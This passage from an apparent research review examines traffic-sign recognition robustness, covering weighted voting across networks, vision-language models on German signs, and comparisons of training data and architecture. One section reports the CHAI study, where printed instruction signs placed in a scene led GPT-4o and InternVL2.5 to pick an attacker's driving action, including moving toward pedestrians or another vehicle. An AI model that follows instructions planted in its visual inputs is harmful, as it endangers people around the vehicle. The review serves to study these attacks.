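If two architectures have different weaknesses, a system that runs both might avoid some of the mistakes of each. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on the same German signs and combined their probabilities for each label k:

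p(k) = w₁p₁(k) + w₂p₂(k) + w₃p₃(k)

Each network's weight w in the vote depends on how dangerous its mistakes are. Reading "stop" as a speed limit counts ten times as much as a minor confusion, and harmless confusions are not counted. In the first test on clean signs, EfficientNetB0 had 57 percent of the vote and AlexNet had 13 percent.

On roughly 6,300 images with PGD perturbations of up to 0.03, the systems performed as follows:

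| System | Correct | Dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 46.9% | 539 |
| VGG16 | 56.8% | 195 |
| EfficientNetB0 | 55.5% | 118 |
| Majority vote | 61.7% | 338 |
| Average of probabilities, equal weights | 61.9% | 66 |
| Average of probabilities, safety weights | 62.2% | 48 |

Gao and colleagues compare the vote mainly with AlexNet, the weakest of the three networks, which makes the improvement look like 15 points. Against the best single network it is 5.4 points, and more than a third of the labels are still wrong. The drop in dangerous errors, from 118 for the safest single network to 48, is more impressive. Most of that drop comes from averaging probabilities, since averaging with equal weights already reduces the number to 66. The majority vote did badly on this measure, probably because the system used AlexNet's answer whenever all three networks disagreed.

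The experiment used faint perturbations of image files, so it provides little evidence about stickers. Voting helps only to the extent that the networks make different mistakes. Networks trained on the same images often share weaknesses, and an attacker who knows about the vote can compute a perturbation against all the networks at once.

### Vision-language models

In 2025, MohajerAnsari and colleagues tested six vision-language models on GTSRB images of German traffic signs, with and without shadows. Given the instruction "Identify this traffic sign." and no further training, the models correctly identified between 1 and 31 percent of the clean images, far fewer than the small networks of 2012 did. This is the most direct test so far of whether a model that can read might recognise a stop sign from its word when the paint or outline has changed.

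After training on GTSRB, the six models scored 88 to 99 percent on clean signs and 80 to 87 percent on shadowed ones. Versions also trained on two other driving tasks scored up to 91 percent on shadowed signs. YOLOv5-cls and ViT-small, trained on the same signs, scored 56 and 23 percent. The abstract reports an average loss under attack of less than 8 percent, but that figure includes lane-keeping and vehicle detection. On signs alone, the loss was 8 to 16 points. The paper also gives conflicting results for its best model, NVILA-8B. A chart shows it staying near 98 percent under attack, but the results table lists 86 or 91 percent.

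The vision-language models held up better, but it is hard to say why, because they differ from the other models in architecture, size and training data. They have billions of weights and had learned from huge collections of captioned pictures before they saw a German sign. The test also averages over all the sign classes, most of which have no words, so it doesn't show whether such a model would read STOP on a blue or stickered octagon.

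Slow responses limit the use of larger models in cars. LLaVA-7B needed 851 milliseconds per answer on a data-centre processor, during which a car at 50 km/h travels almost 12 metres. NVILA-8B reportedly needed 80 milliseconds, within the usual 100-millisecond target, but a car's computer is much less powerful than a data-centre processor. LAMDA is an attempt to solve this problem by transferring some of the larger models' robustness to a network small enough for a vehicle.

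The ability to read also creates a weakness that ordinary sign classifiers don't have. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed signs with printed instructions in a scene where a vehicle should have braked for pedestrians. The model received the camera images and chose the driving action. With the signs present, GPT-4o chose the attacker's intended action in 81.8 percent of tests, and in 81.9 percent on images that the researchers had not used to design the signs. Without a sign, it chose that action in 2.1 percent of tests on the new images.

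InternVL2.5, a smaller open model, gave the attacker's chosen action in 54.7 percent of the first set of tests. On the new images, it did so 51.3 percent of the time with the sign and 33.1 percent without it. The sign therefore added only about 18 points, and the model was unreliable even without an attack.

A sign's colours could change the model's decision even when the word stayed the same. In one example, GPT-4o correctly chose to stop when the scene contained a sign reading "Proceed", but chose to proceed when the researchers changed only the sign's colours. Across the driving task, the success rate with GPT-4o was 66.2 percent for plain designs, such as black and white, and 84.2 percent when the researchers optimised the appearance as well as the wording. With InternVL2.5, the rates were 50.6 and 55.2 percent.

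Printed signs also worked on a small robotic car with another vehicle in its path. GPT-4o gave the attacker's command in 88 to 93 percent of tests with a sign and 4 percent without one. In one case, the model's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision and then cited the sign as a reason to move forward.

These signs were added to the scene, rather than being altered stop signs, and both models date from 2024. The results don't show how newer models respond or that any production car takes driving commands from such a model. But they make it doubtful that replacing a classifier with a vision-language model would remove the problem of misleading signs, because it can respond to text that a classifier would ignore.

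### Data changed, model changed, or both

The table sorts the experiments by what changed between the networks that the researchers compared.

| | Same architecture and method | Different architecture or method |
|---|---|---|
| Same training images | Repeated training from new random weights: hardly studied on signs | Pavlitska and colleagues: eight networks on each dataset. MohajerAnsari and colleagues: adversarial training. MohajerAnsari and colleagues: LAMDA. Gao and colleagues: voting |
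| Different training images | Geirhos and colleagues: repainted photographs. *Synset Signset Germany*: real or rendered signs. Hapuarachchi and colleagues: clean or poisoned signs | Pavlitska and colleagues: three networks on two datasets, with printed signs. Saxena and colleagues: two networks, with and without masks. MohajerAnsari and colleagues: vision-language models against classifiers |

Few experiments train the same architecture on the same images more than once, which weakens comparisons where the architecture or images change. Two networks with the same architecture and images can still differ because they start from different random weights. Saxena and colleagues trained each network once, and the LAMDA study trained one model for each of its 72 settings. Without repeated runs, nobody can tell whether a gain of one or two points comes from the method or from chance.

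The bottom-right cell has more entries, but few of them separate the effects of the data from those of the model. Separating them requires training every architecture on every set of images, as Pavlitska and colleagues did. However, their physical results cover six combinations of architecture and dataset, with two altered signs each, and the two datasets differ in too many ways to show which property of the images mattered. The vision-language comparison doesn't separate the effects either, because it changes everything at once.

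Colour is the most obvious gap in these studies. None of them trains several sign networks both with and without recoloured stop signs and then tests them all on a real sign in the wrong colour.
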